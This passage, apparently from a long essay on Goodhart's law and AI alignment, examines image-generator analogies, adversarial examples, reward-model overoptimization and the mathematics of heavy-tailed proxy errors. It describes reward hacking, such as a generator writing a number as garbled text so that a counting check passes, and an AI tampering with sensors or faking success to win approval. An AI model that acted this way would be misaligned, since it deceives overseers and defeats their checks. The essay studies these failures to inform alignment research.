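All four premises depend at least partly on facts about future systems. The match on familiar states could fail because training produces an AI with quite different values, as Soares expects. The argument would then lose its starting point, but that would hardly be reassuring. A match that extended to unfamiliar states would be a better reason for hope. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes it as somewhat comforting that machine-learning systems have often worked outside the conditions of their training. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they may still be reliable enough to use.

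The premise about search would be false if developers built AI systems that chose among ordinary options, as a quantilizer does, or used powerful systems only for tasks with limited effects. The mathematics of Goodhart's law doesn't determine whether they will do either.

The premise about overrated states is partly statistical. If the proxy is P = U + *e*, where U is the true goal and *e* is the error, the distribution of the errors determines whether a very high P comes mostly from U or mostly from *e*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the highest scores and the true goal become negatively correlated. The premise would therefore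 be harmless if errors were small everywhere, or if very large ones were rare enough. Grace's critics concede the first point, but they expect learned values to contain a few huge errors, such as a high score for a world in which someone has tampered with the sensors.

If strong optimization turns small errors in values into worthless outcomes, it should do the same with small differences between two people's values, so human differences partly test the premise. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given complete power over the future, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. If he is right, something stops small differences between people from leading to worthless outcomes, and it would be useful to know whether an AI trained on human judgments would have it too.

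Scarcity is the safest premise, because the matter and energy within any AI's reach are finite. The claim that underweighted things would lose enough resources to matter could be false, because some of them need few resources. An AI that valued human company only slightly could provide for it with a tiny part of a galaxy, if the value it placed on additional amounts of everything else leveled off at some point. If that value never leveled off, the AI would always have a better use for the same matter, unless its score gave rapidly rising weight to human company as that company became scarce.

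## Whether the generated-faces analogy holds

Readers of Grace's 2022 post argued at length about her comparison of values to faces. Critics doubted that the machine-generated portraits were much evidence about an AI searching for the best possible future, though hardly anyone disputed that the portraits were good. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how image generators work.

### How a face generator works

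The portraits came from a GAN (generative adversarial network), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, a step that *Generative data as a substrate for visual analysis* (Isola, 2021) illustrates with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The discriminator takes in a mixture of real photographs and generated pictures and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training makes the discriminator better at identifying fakes and the generator better at producing pictures that pass as real. If the generator left out noses, the discriminator would soon treat a missing nose as a sign of a fake, and the generator would have to draw noses to get its pictures past the discriminator.

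It is tempting to think of the discriminator's score as a measure of how facelike a picture is, but it measures something else. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and showed that the best possible discriminator gives a picture *x* the score

D(*x*) = p(*x*) / (p(*x*) + g(*x*)),

where p(*x*) is how probable the picture is among real photographs and g(*x*) is how probable it is among the generator's pictures. A picture three times as probable among the photographs scores 0.75. If the generator became perfect, every picture it could produce would score 0.5, however handsome or plain the face. For pictures that neither source ever produces, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so training does nothing to fix the score there.

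Many newer image generators are diffusion models. Developers add noise to photographs and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* describes this as splitting one difficult task into many easier ones, which the network learns separately and then carries out in sequence. The steps are meant to produce a typical face, though they can look like a search for better and better ones. Researchers have tried to cut the number of steps, sometimes to one, without changing what the model is supposed to produce.

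Both kinds of generator draw samples, and a type of face appears in their output roughly as often as in the training photographs. A maximizer would instead search for the one picture with the highest score.

The difference matters even if the pictures and the score stay the same. Suppose a generator draws a monstrous face once in a million attempts, and a flawed score rates that face above every normal one. Someone who draws one picture has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the monster. Drawing a thousand pictures and keeping the one with the highest score raises the chance to about 0.1 percent, and drawing ten million raises it to over 99.99 percent. The generator hasn't changed, but its rare error now almost always determines the result.

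### The argument over the most facelike image

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that someone should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but expected that the most facelike thing it could produce would not look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections. Another was that people might not know how to aim an AI at a human concept.

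A defender of Grace's analogy thought the request was confused, because a GAN already has a natural candidate for its most central face, the one it generates when every input is zero. The inputs are random numbers drawn from bell curves that peak at zero. The defender fed all zeros to a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA and posted the result, which was a normal face.

This experiment finds the most probable input, which is not the same as the picture with the highest score. One critic explained the difference with essays. Someone who wants to write a really good essay is looking for the one that does best by their standard of quality, not the one people are most likely to write, so that standard has to be reliable for the essays it rates highest. The critic added that the most probable text is a single word or, if one corrects for length, the same word repeated.

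The most probable outcome can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred flips is all heads, although nobody would expect to see it. A typical sequence has about sixty heads, mixed in with the tails.

Pictures behave in a similar way. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models toward the images to which the models assign the highest probability density. They got cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures instead of typical photographs. The models had learned what photographs look like, since their ordinary samples were realistic, but they assign a higher density to pictures with little detail than to pictures with a lot of it. Getting a normal face from the all-zeros input therefore depends on looking for the peak among inputs. The peak among pictures can be somewhere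 else because the generator stretches some regions of its input and squeezes others.

The cartoons and the repeated word are monotonous rather than monstrous, like the mind Yudkowsky describes that replays one superb experience forever. A sampler reproduces the variety in its training data even if nobody specifies that variety is good, whereas a maximizer keeps variety only if doing so raises its score.

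### The defense of diffusion models

The longest defense of Grace's analogy came from a commenter who thought Soares had the wrong technology in mind. Soares's objection would apply to DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that altered pictures to excite parts of an image-recognition network and filled them with eyes and dog faces. But diffusion models, the commenter pointed out, combine a model of what realistic images look like with a second model that checks how well an image fits the request, rather than maximizing how facelike a picture is.

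One can write the combination as

probability of *x* ∝ p(*x*) × q(*x*)^λ,

where p(*x*) is how probable the image is in general, q(*x*) is how well it fits the request, and λ is the weight on the fit. With λ at zero, the system ignores the request and draws any realistic image. With λ at 1, it draws a realistic image of the right kind. As λ grows, the fit matters more and realism matters less, until the system is in effect a maximizer of q.

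The commenter agreed that a large λ produces bizarre images, but compared choosing such a value to building a great AI and then crippling it on purpose. An AI that planned this way would use a model of how the world could realistically go in place of p, and a score for how good the outcome is in place of q. If someone set λ too high, the commenter expected the equivalent of a grotesque face to be an unrealistic plan that would fail without hurting anyone.

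That last step seems unjustified, because a plan can be realistic and bad. Suppose an AI can do its job honestly or tamper with the sensors that report on its work. The honest plan has a p of 0.01 and a score of 0.5, and the tampering plan has a p of one in a million and a score of 0.99. With λ at 1, the AI is about 5,000 times as likely to choose the honest plan. With λ at 14, tampering is slightly more likely, and with λ at 20 it is about 86 times as likely. The tampering plan has a low p because it is unusual, but it would work. An accurate model of the world would not prevent the tampering, because the error is in the score.

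The example also partly supports the commenter, because the same flawed score is nearly harmless when λ is small. A critic objected that keeping λ small sacrifices quality for typicality. This matters little when people want pictures of faces, because faces are common in the training data. But the critic predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to push it toward faces, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. The critic thought that most good futures would also look strange to people today, so a planner that stayed close to the familiar could not reach them. It might not even be able to use plans very different from those people had already tried.

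The defender replied that a planner could keep learning to do new things from the results of its own plans, much as people have little trouble imagining strange futures. Each round of learning would take the planner further from the human examples that made it safe, unless its scoring function improved at the same pace. The defender thought developers could retrain the planner and scoring function together fairly easily.

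The critic's objection is also weaker when the goal is a tolerable future rather than an ideal one. A planner that stayed close to familiar kinds of good life might miss the best futures, but Grace's argument does not require it to find them. A world like the present one but with much less disease and poverty would be tolerable by almost anyone's standards.

Another critic said that the GAN that made Grace's portraits has a discriminator, and that searching for the picture it rates most highly would probably produce something horrifying. The defender answered that people usually don't do that unless they want something horrifying. The two nearly agreed about pictures, but the critic's main claim was that systems that recreate samples from human data cannot do better than people, and that developers who want more will turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get a high score.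 Other critics of Grace also argued that there are no examples of superhuman performance to sample from, and that the obvious way to exceed human performance is to optimize against a learned score.

A copy of typical human work is no better than the original, but a system that drew samples of good work quickly, cheaply and without tiring could still achieve far more than any person. Whether that would satisfy developers is a separate question from whether the analogy holds.

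### Pictures that maximize a classifier's score

Researchers have run versions of Soares's test, mostly with classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool the network but would not fool a person. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* traces this weakness to the same property that makes networks trainable. Developers can calculate how a small change in any of a network's weights would affect its output, and an attacker can use the same kind of calculation to find which pixels to change.

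In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used simulated evolution to search for pictures that a classifier would put in a given category with high confidence. They began with random images, kept those with the highest scores, altered them at random and repeated the process. One classifier had learned a thousand categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The resulting pictures looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifier's median confidence in one set of them was about 88 percent. The search also found meaningless images that a handwritten-digit classifier labeled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

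Some of the patterns did relate to their category. The picture for "school bus" had yellow and black stripes but no wheels or windows. The researchers explained that evolution needed to produce only the features that distinguish one category from the others. No other category had that striping, so the classifier could identify a school bus without detecting wheels.

When the researchers retrained the ImageNet classifier with the fooling pictures as an additional category and ran the search again, its median confidence in the new pictures fell to about 12 percent. But the digit network remained easy to fool through repeated rounds of retraining. A GAN's discriminator gets this kind of correction throughout training, because the generator keeps finding its mistakes and the discriminator keeps learning from them. One reader of Grace's post predicted that if developers stopped training the discriminator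 but kept training the generator, the faces would start to look weird and inhuman.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, shows that the images an optimizer finds depend heavily on how its search is constrained. When they changed pixels freely to excite one part of a network, they got pictures full of meaningless high-frequency patterns. Adding constraints that favored natural-looking images produced recognizable textures, eyes and parts of animals. The network contained something like the right concept in both cases, but only the constrained search produced a recognizable picture of it.

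All this fits Soares's expectation, but later results favor Grace's more. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer even after an attacker has slightly changed the picture. At each step, the developers look for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier on the altered picture. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras, Tran and colleagues (2019) used a classifier trained this way to search for pictures that maximized its score for a category. They started from blurry random images and got recognizable dogs, birds and other objects. By one common measure of image quality, their pictures for ImageNet categories did better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. However, that measure relies on another classifier, so it is also a proxy.

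Ordinary classifiers therefore fail Soares's test, but learned concepts need not fail it. A different kind of training moved the highest-scoring pictures much closer to what people have in mind. Although this training used only tiny changes to photographs, the classifier's score was still a useful guide for the much larger change from a blur to a dog.

This does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Santurkar and colleagues searched only within a certain distance of their starting image, so they did not find the highest score among all possible pictures. Second, adversarial training requires someone to know the right answer for each altered picture. This is easy for small changes, because a dog with slightly different pixels is still a dog, but nobody has an equally simple rule for judging a slightly altered civilization.

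### Generators trained toward a score

Developers now often train an image generator further so that its pictures score highly on a separate scoring model. This is a closer analogy to the dispute about AI values than Grace's portraits or the fooling images, because developers start with a good sampler and then optimize it for a learned proxy.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner, Du and colleagues (2023) trained image generators to raise several different scores. Some, such as a score for attractive pictures, at first improved the pictures as intended. In one test, the researchers asked for a certain number of animals and had a model that answers questions about images check the count. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture as garbled text, which the scoring model marked as correct, so a picture could score well on a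 request for six turtles without showing six turtles. Pushing too hard on the other scores eventually ruined the pictures as well, and the researchers inspected the results to stop training before that happened.

Newer methods keep the gains for longer by holding the generator near its starting point. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained an image generator to follow instructions about the number, color and position of objects. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 63 to 95 percent with little visible loss of quality. To keep the generator close to the original model, they used a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without the penalty, the generator still got high scores, but its pictures became worse on some tasks, and they lost variety when it was trained on a score for human preferences.

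These results suggest that optimizing a learned score can produce real improvements when something else keeps the output realistic. They also explain why both sides of the 2022 exchange could cite image generators. Grace's defenders were thinking of systems that combine a score with a model of realistic pictures, while her critics were thinking of what happens when the score outweighs that model. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models.

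People could see the failures in all these experiments. Anybody who sees a picture with "six" written across it and no turtles knows the score is wrong. The developers could then change the score, strengthen the penalty or stop sooner.

### What would excite a human face detector

Some of Grace's defenders doubted that people themselves would pass Soares's test. An image optimized to excite the part of a person's brain that detects faces might be grotesque too. Cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may be a mild example.

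Ponce, Xiao, Schade and colleagues (2019) did something close to this with monkeys in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that helps to recognize objects. They showed a monkey a set of synthetic images, kept the ones that made a neuron fire most, and combined and altered the codes that produced them to create the next set. After many rounds, the images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural pictures did. Some contained distorted parts of faces or bodies, and others resembled no familiar object.

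Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network that predicts how neurons in V4, an earlier visual area, respond to pictures. They searched for synthetic pictures with a high predicted response and showed them to monkeys. At most of the sites they tested, these pictures, which were mostly strange textures, caused more activity than any natural image in their comparison set.

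A study of people had less exotic results. Ratan Murty, Bashivan, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, built models that predict the response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. When they used an image generator to find pictures with the highest predicted response, they got pictures of faces. However, the generator had learned from natural images, so it could not easily produce truly alien pictures. An unrestricted search might have found something other than faces.

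The experiments show that a single neuron can respond most strongly to a bizarre image even when the visual system as a whole has the concept of a face. People don't rely on one neuron to recognize a face. Someone who saw one of the evolved images would find it odd, because the rest of the brain would detect what was wrong with it.

This weakens Soares's test of whether an AI has learned a concept, since a component of a brain that plainly has the concept could fail it. But it does not make strong optimization any safer. If people would also rate strange things highest, an AI that copied human judgment perfectly would have the same weakness. People mostly avoid trouble because nobody is searching every possible image for the one that will fool them.

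One critic of Grace went further and imagined replacing the learned score with many perfect human labelers. The critic expected that optimizing for their approval would still go badly by default, because people can be wrong about whether a state of the world is good. An AI with a very hard task might find it easier to build a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it, than to do the work. The defender of diffusion models asked why an AI would build one unless it was already deceptive. But an AI could do so without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards whatever looks best to the labelers, it will favor a false front that looks better than an honest partial success.

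### From faces to futures

A generated face succeeds if it looks exactly like a photograph of a human face, but a future can look right to the people who judge it and still be bad. In a conversation about Grace's post, two readers used the example of an AI that has to keep a diamond in a room watched by a camera. The camera shows the same thing whether the diamond is there or a thief has put a photograph of it in front of the lens, so training the AI on what the camera shows cannot teach it to prefer the diamond to the photograph.

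The discriminator in a GAN trains on photographs, which are what it is supposed to recognize, whereas a learner of human values gets only people's judgments about lives and societies, and those people may be missing facts that would change their minds.

Errors also do more harm. One of the same readers guessed that in a million pictures from the website Grace used, one or two would look very unrealistic. That would be an excellent record for a portrait generator, since people can throw the bad pictures away and use them to improve the next version. But an AI that ran an economy might make a million important decisions in a week, and some might be impossible to undo. Even if errors were rare, the worst one could be very harmful. This objection applies even to an AI that never maximizes anything, so keeping λ small would not answer it. The objection is weaker if single decisions have limited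 effects and people can reverse them, as Grace expects in many cases.

One of Grace's defenders thought that Soares had misread the analogy. On the defender's reading, Grace claimed that a learned model of something complicated does not leave out an important part, unlike Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind, which leaves out boredom. Image generators are good evidence for that claim, since they hardly ever leave out a nose. On this reading, Grace never claimed that a discriminator could withstand a determined search.

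The analogy fits some kinds of training better than others. A generator has to reproduce whole examples, so training penalizes it for omitting anything visible. A classifier has to learn only what separates one category from another, which is why one could mistake yellow and black stripes for a school bus. An AI that learned to write convincing descriptions of good lives would be like the generator, and its descriptions would presumably include novelty, friendship and everything else that people regularly mention. A model trained to pick the better of two lives would be closer to a classifier. It could ignore consciousness, for example, if none of its training comparisons depended on it.

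Developers usually train a modern AI system to predict text or images before they train it on human judgments. The score it learns from those judgments can therefore build on concepts it needed for prediction. This makes a missing component less likely than in a classifier trained from scratch, but still possible.

Grace's portraits are thus a good reason to doubt that a well-trained AI's idea of the good life would be missing a major part. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if an AI searched for the life that scored highest. The classifiers of Santurkar and colleagues are more relevant to that question and give some reason for hope, since training them against deliberate attacks made their highest-scoring pictures look far more realistic. Nobody has shown that the same would work for a score over whole futures, where the attacker might be more capable than the people checking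 the answers.

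## When small errors stay small and when they do not

The results of the image experiments depended on how strongly the search optimized the score and what kind of error the score contained. Simple mathematics shows how these factors interact. A nearly correct score can be completely safe or ruinous when the strongest possible optimizer pursues it, and the average size of its errors is not enough to tell which.

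### A bound that holds for any optimizer

Suppose that the proxy P is never far wrong: in every state *w*, P(*w*) and U(*w*) differ by at most some small amount ε. As before, *ŵ* is the state with the highest proxy score and *w\** is the state with the highest true utility. Three facts follow:

1. U(*ŵ*) ≥ P(*ŵ*) − ε, because the proxy overrates *ŵ* by at most ε.
2. P(*ŵ*) ≥ P(*w\**), because no state has a higher proxy score than *ŵ*.
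3. P(*w\**) ≥ U(*w\**) − ε, because the proxy underrates *w\** by at most ε.

Putting them together gives

U(*ŵ*) ≥ U(*w\**) − 2ε,

so the regret is at most 2ε. If a town-planning AI is never off by more than one point out of a hundred, the plan it picks is at most two points worse than the best one. It can lose the full two points if it rates a plan worth 52 and a plan worth 50 both at 51, and then happens to build the worse one.

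The proof does not depend on optimization strength. An AI that searched every possible arrangement of matter in the galaxy would have the same guarantee as one that compared three drafts. So enough optimization does not always turn a small error into a disaster. Some of Grace's critics state this bound themselves. They think most differences between people's values are also small in this way, which would explain why one person's ideal future need not look worthless to another.

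The bound requires the proxy to be nearly right in *every* state the AI can bring about. In the earlier example, the AI's proxy adds up novelty and comfort, although people need both. This proxy is within 0.03 of the true value whenever novelty gets between 40 and 60 percent of the resources. If the AI could choose only among those splits, it could lose at most 0.06 and would actually lose about 0.02. It does terrible damage only because it can also choose a split that gives novelty nothing.

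### One bad plan in a million

What worries Grace's critics is a score with a few huge errors, whose average error could still be tiny.

Suppose an AI chooses among a million plans. It scores all of them correctly except one, which is worth −100 but gets the top score, 100. The mean error is 200 divided by a million, or 0.0002. Someone who tested the AI on 10,000 plans picked at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding no mistake.

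As with the image generator's rare monstrous face, the danger depends on how many plans the AI compares before picking the highest-scoring one. Suppose the other plans' values are spread evenly from 0 to 90.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing the bad plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 45 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 89.1 |
| 700 | 0.07% | 89.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 88.1 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 71 |
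| 1,000,000 | 100% | −100 |

Searching more plans helps a great deal at first, but the expected value peaks at about 700 plans. Beyond that, the AI can gain almost nothing from finding a better ordinary plan, while its chance of finding the bad one keeps growing.

The result in this example depends on where the error is. If the AI had instead given a score of −100 to a plan worth 100, the mean error would be the same, but a full search would pick the next best plan and lose 10 points. If the bad plan had scored 50, a full search would never choose it. Only overrated plans near the top of the ranking are dangerous, so the critics need a reason to expect a learned score's worst mistakes to be there.

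### Tampering with the sensors

In their main example, developers train a score on people's judgments of what cameras and instruments show. In ordinary cases the instruments are accurate, so the score is too. But a capable AI could hack all the sensors to make things look fine when they were not. The score would still be high, because the people who trained it would have been fooled by the same pictures. The faked picture may even score higher than anything the AI could honestly achieve.

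The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies this as "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of the diamond watched by cameras, where a machine-learning system predicts what the cameras will record. ARC wants to distinguish cases where the system predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts tampering.

ARC's *ELK prize results* compares two ways an AI could answer questions about such a prediction. A "direct translator" reports what the system predicts will happen, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. When nobody tampers with anything, both say the diamond is still there. They differ only when someone has tampered with the cameras, and then only the direct translator says the diamond is gone.

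Tests on ordinary cases can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Adding cases of tampering to the training data helps only if the people who label them know about the tampering. Otherwise, they will mark the direct translator's correct answer as a mistake, and the human simulator will have the lower training error. ARC considered rewarding answers that vary more, since the direct translator sometimes answers no when the human simulator answers yes. But an AI could get that reward by picking at random among the possible worlds that fit what the cameras show.

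This is a more worrying kind of error than a slightly wrong concept of justice. Human disagreement about values is no evidence that this error is tolerable either, since people with quite different values would presumably all object to the tampering if they knew about it. But the example assumes the AI can control all the evidence people rely on. Independent instruments and surprise inspections would make evidence harder to fake, and an AI that found honest work easier would have less reason to fake it.

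### Training error and regret

Developers usually judge a learned score by its average error on a set of examples. It is possible to calculate how much protection a low average gives. Let p(*w*) be the share of the examples that show state *w*, and let δ be the average size of the error. An error in state *w* adds its size times p(*w*) to the average, so it can't be larger than δ/p(*w*). By the same reasoning as before, the regret of a maximizer is at most

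δ / p_min,

where p_min is the share of the rarest state that the AI could bring about. If each of the million plans is equally common in the data, this comes to 0.0002 divided by one millionth, or 200. That is enough to allow a fall from 100 to −100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, developers would have to reduce the average error to 0.00001. If the AI can reach a state that never appears in the data, p_min is zero and even a perfect training record guarantees nothing.

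Low training error does protect a weaker optimizer. If an AI makes no plan more than *k* times as likely as it is in the data, the expected size of the error in the plan it chooses is at most *k* × δ. Quantilizers rely on this bound. Taking the best of 100 random plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, so the expected error is at most 0.02. For the best of 100,000, it is at most 20, which matches a 10 percent chance of an error of 200.

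An AI can also make its training data outdated by changing the world. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a small simulation of a program that recommends 100 items in a row to one user. After each item, the user says whether they would have liked more or less of some quality, and the program adjusts its next recommendation. Each recommendation also shifts the user's taste. The measure of success is correct except that it underestimates this shift. It gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, but the true weight is 5.

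The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the program, which differed only in how far they moved after each answer. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. One wrong number in the measure therefore deprived the user of 98 percent of the achievable satisfaction. The researchers consider such a simple example suggestive, but not compelling, evidence about real systems. It shows why testing a program on a fixed record of past users can miss the harm it would do, since the record doesn't change with the program's recommendations.

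### Selecting on a noisy score

Many scores are a bit wrong nearly everywhere, with no fixed limit on the error. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) modeled this case as P = U + *e*, where *e* is a random error. They treated optimization as picking at random from all options that score at least *t*, and asked how the expected value of U changes as *t* rises.

Suppose first that U and *e* are independent and that both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true utility of an option that scores exactly *t* is

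*t* × Cov(U, P) / Var(P) = *t* × 1/2.

The covariance is 1 because U has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the error, and the variance is 2 because U and the error each contribute 1. An option that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. As in the test of sprinters, the highest scorer is still the best choice. With noisier errors, the expected value is a smaller fraction of the score, but more selection still helps.

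This happens because extreme values of a bell curve are very rare. An option can score 6 with a utility of 3 and an error of 3, or with a utility of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely. A very high score therefore usually comes from both a fairly high utility and a fairly large error.

### When errors have heavy tails

Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Thomas and Kwa use the example of quantities whose probability falls off in proportion to exp(−√|*x*|). A score of 6 is then almost three times as likely to come from 0 and 6 as from 3 and 3, and a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come from 0 and 100 as from 50 and 50. Very high scores nearly always come from an extreme value of either U or *e*, but not both.

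If U and *e* have equally heavy tails, the expected utility is still half the score, but about half of the top-scoring options are superb and the rest are ordinary. If the error has the heavier tail, the fraction that are superb falls as the threshold rises, and eventually almost every top-scoring option scores high because of error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the gain from selection vanishes under these conditions:

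- U and *e* are independent, and U has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of U is lighter than the tail of *e* by more than a linear factor. For some number *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × Pr(U > *t*) / Pr(*e* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

As the threshold rises, the expected utility of the selected options then returns to the average for all options. They also proved that expected utility instead rises without limit if the errors are independent of U, the errors have tails so light that Pr(*e* > *t* + 1) / Pr(*e* > *t*) goes to zero, as it does for a bell curve, and U has a finite average but no upper limit.

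The value of a future might have a maximum, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes cases where true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors follow an exponential distribution, a borderline case between light and heavy tails, expected utility rises as optimization gets stronger and then levels off, at about 0.99 when the average error is 0.01. If errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, expected utility rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average of 0.5.

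The drop happens because a mediocre option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. So among the options that pass a very high threshold, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

The same paper gives a rough rule for how selective one can safely be with such errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between the score and the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under a bell curve, by contrast, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the score informative down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

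These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. In another of the paper's examples, where both the goal and the errors follow power laws, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million options. A high correlation on ordinary options therefore gives little help in deciding how hard to optimize unless one also knows something about the tails.

### How bad is no better than average?

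As long as the errors are independent of U, selecting for a high score can't give a lower expected U than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the 2023 post, gives a short proof. For any particular error, a total score above the threshold implies that U is at least a certain amount, and knowing this can't lower the expected value of U.

A reader objected that "catastrophic" was the wrong word for this, since a company might take the theorem as proof that optimizing would do no harm in the worst case. One of the post's authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for when a model completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. He added that a random outcome might be much worse for a superintelligent system, which could put the world irreversibly into a random state. The theorem doesn't establish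 whether the average option is harmless or disastrous.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty, which developers use when training language models and image generators. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, a new model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original.

Suppose the original model gives an answer scoring above *x* with probability 1/*x*², so it scores above a million once in a trillion answers. A new model might behave the same way except that it scores that high once in every 10,000 answers. This raises the average score by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002, where zero would mean the two models were identical. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so people get hardly any benefit from the higher average. If the scores followed a standard bell curve instead, the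 same change would require a KL divergence of about 50 million.

Other penalties may do better. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a theorem that Cassidy Laidlaw published in 2025 using chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a rare outcome becomes common. If the proxy and the true goal are sufficiently correlated under the original model, limiting this divergence also limits the gap between them under the new model. But it also prevents the new model from becoming vastly more likely than the original to do any particular thing, so the method is probably useful only if the original is already very capable.

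Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 pieces of text written by a language model and found that the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text and found none that would produce large gains at a low KL divergence. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, training harder should not have reduced quality, but it did in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality.

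### When errors depend on the goal

Thomas and Kwa already doubted the independence assumption in 2023. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and be harder to evaluate, so both U and the error should vary more among such plans. However, some very good plans may be easier to evaluate. For example, a computer can check a formal proof. A reviewer of their post raised the stronger objection that if a research proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, its judges' mistakes will look nothing like random noise.

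Kwa and colleagues show that the hopeful theorem can fail when errors are not independent of utility. Suppose that utility follows a standard normal distribution, and that the score's error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. But an option can score at least 10 in only two ways. It can have a utility of at least 10, which has a probability of less than one in 10²³, or it can have a utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, which has a probability of about four in ten million. Strong selection therefore yields options with utilities between −1 and 1, and even stronger selection can't do much better.

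If the noise were the same everywhere, the score would be less accurate, but expected utility would keep rising by a fifth of a point for every point of score. Removing the errors from the best options made selection worse, because only mediocre options could still have their scores raised by chance. Developers might accidentally do something similar if they improved a reward model on the cases they cared about most and neglected the rest.

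Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the theory to errors that depend on the goal. Suppose that U and the error follow a joint bell curve, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. At a high threshold *t*, the expected utility is about

*t* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that U varies more than the error. This makes the fraction positive, so utility keeps rising without limit as selection increases. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and utility falls toward zero among the selected options.

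If the error varies more than U, the fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers utility by a quarter of a point. But the score would then be negatively correlated with utility among ordinary options too, so even a simple test would probably show that something was wrong.

In their other example, which is harder to dismiss, utility averages 1 and can't fall below 0, the errors follow a power law, and the largest errors tend to belong to the options with the lowest utility. Selecting for high scores then drives expected utility toward 0, the worst possible value. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², options that score above 100 have an expected utility of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/*x*³, a lighter tail, it is about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes the result worse because a huge error then requires an even lower utility.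 This reverses the usual lesson that lighter tails are safer, so developers can't judge the danger from the distribution of errors alone.

The outcome can be worse still if utility has no lower limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of utility, yet expected utility falls without limit as selection gets stronger. It is enough for the errors to have thicker tails where utility is lower. A developer who checked the average and spread of the errors would find them the same for good and bad options.

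Sensor tampering might well follow this pattern, since the largest overestimates would occur in worlds where an AI has taken control of what people see. But these constructed examples prove only that a score can look accurate and unbiased and still be disastrous to optimize, not that training tends to produce such scores.

### Close by which measure?

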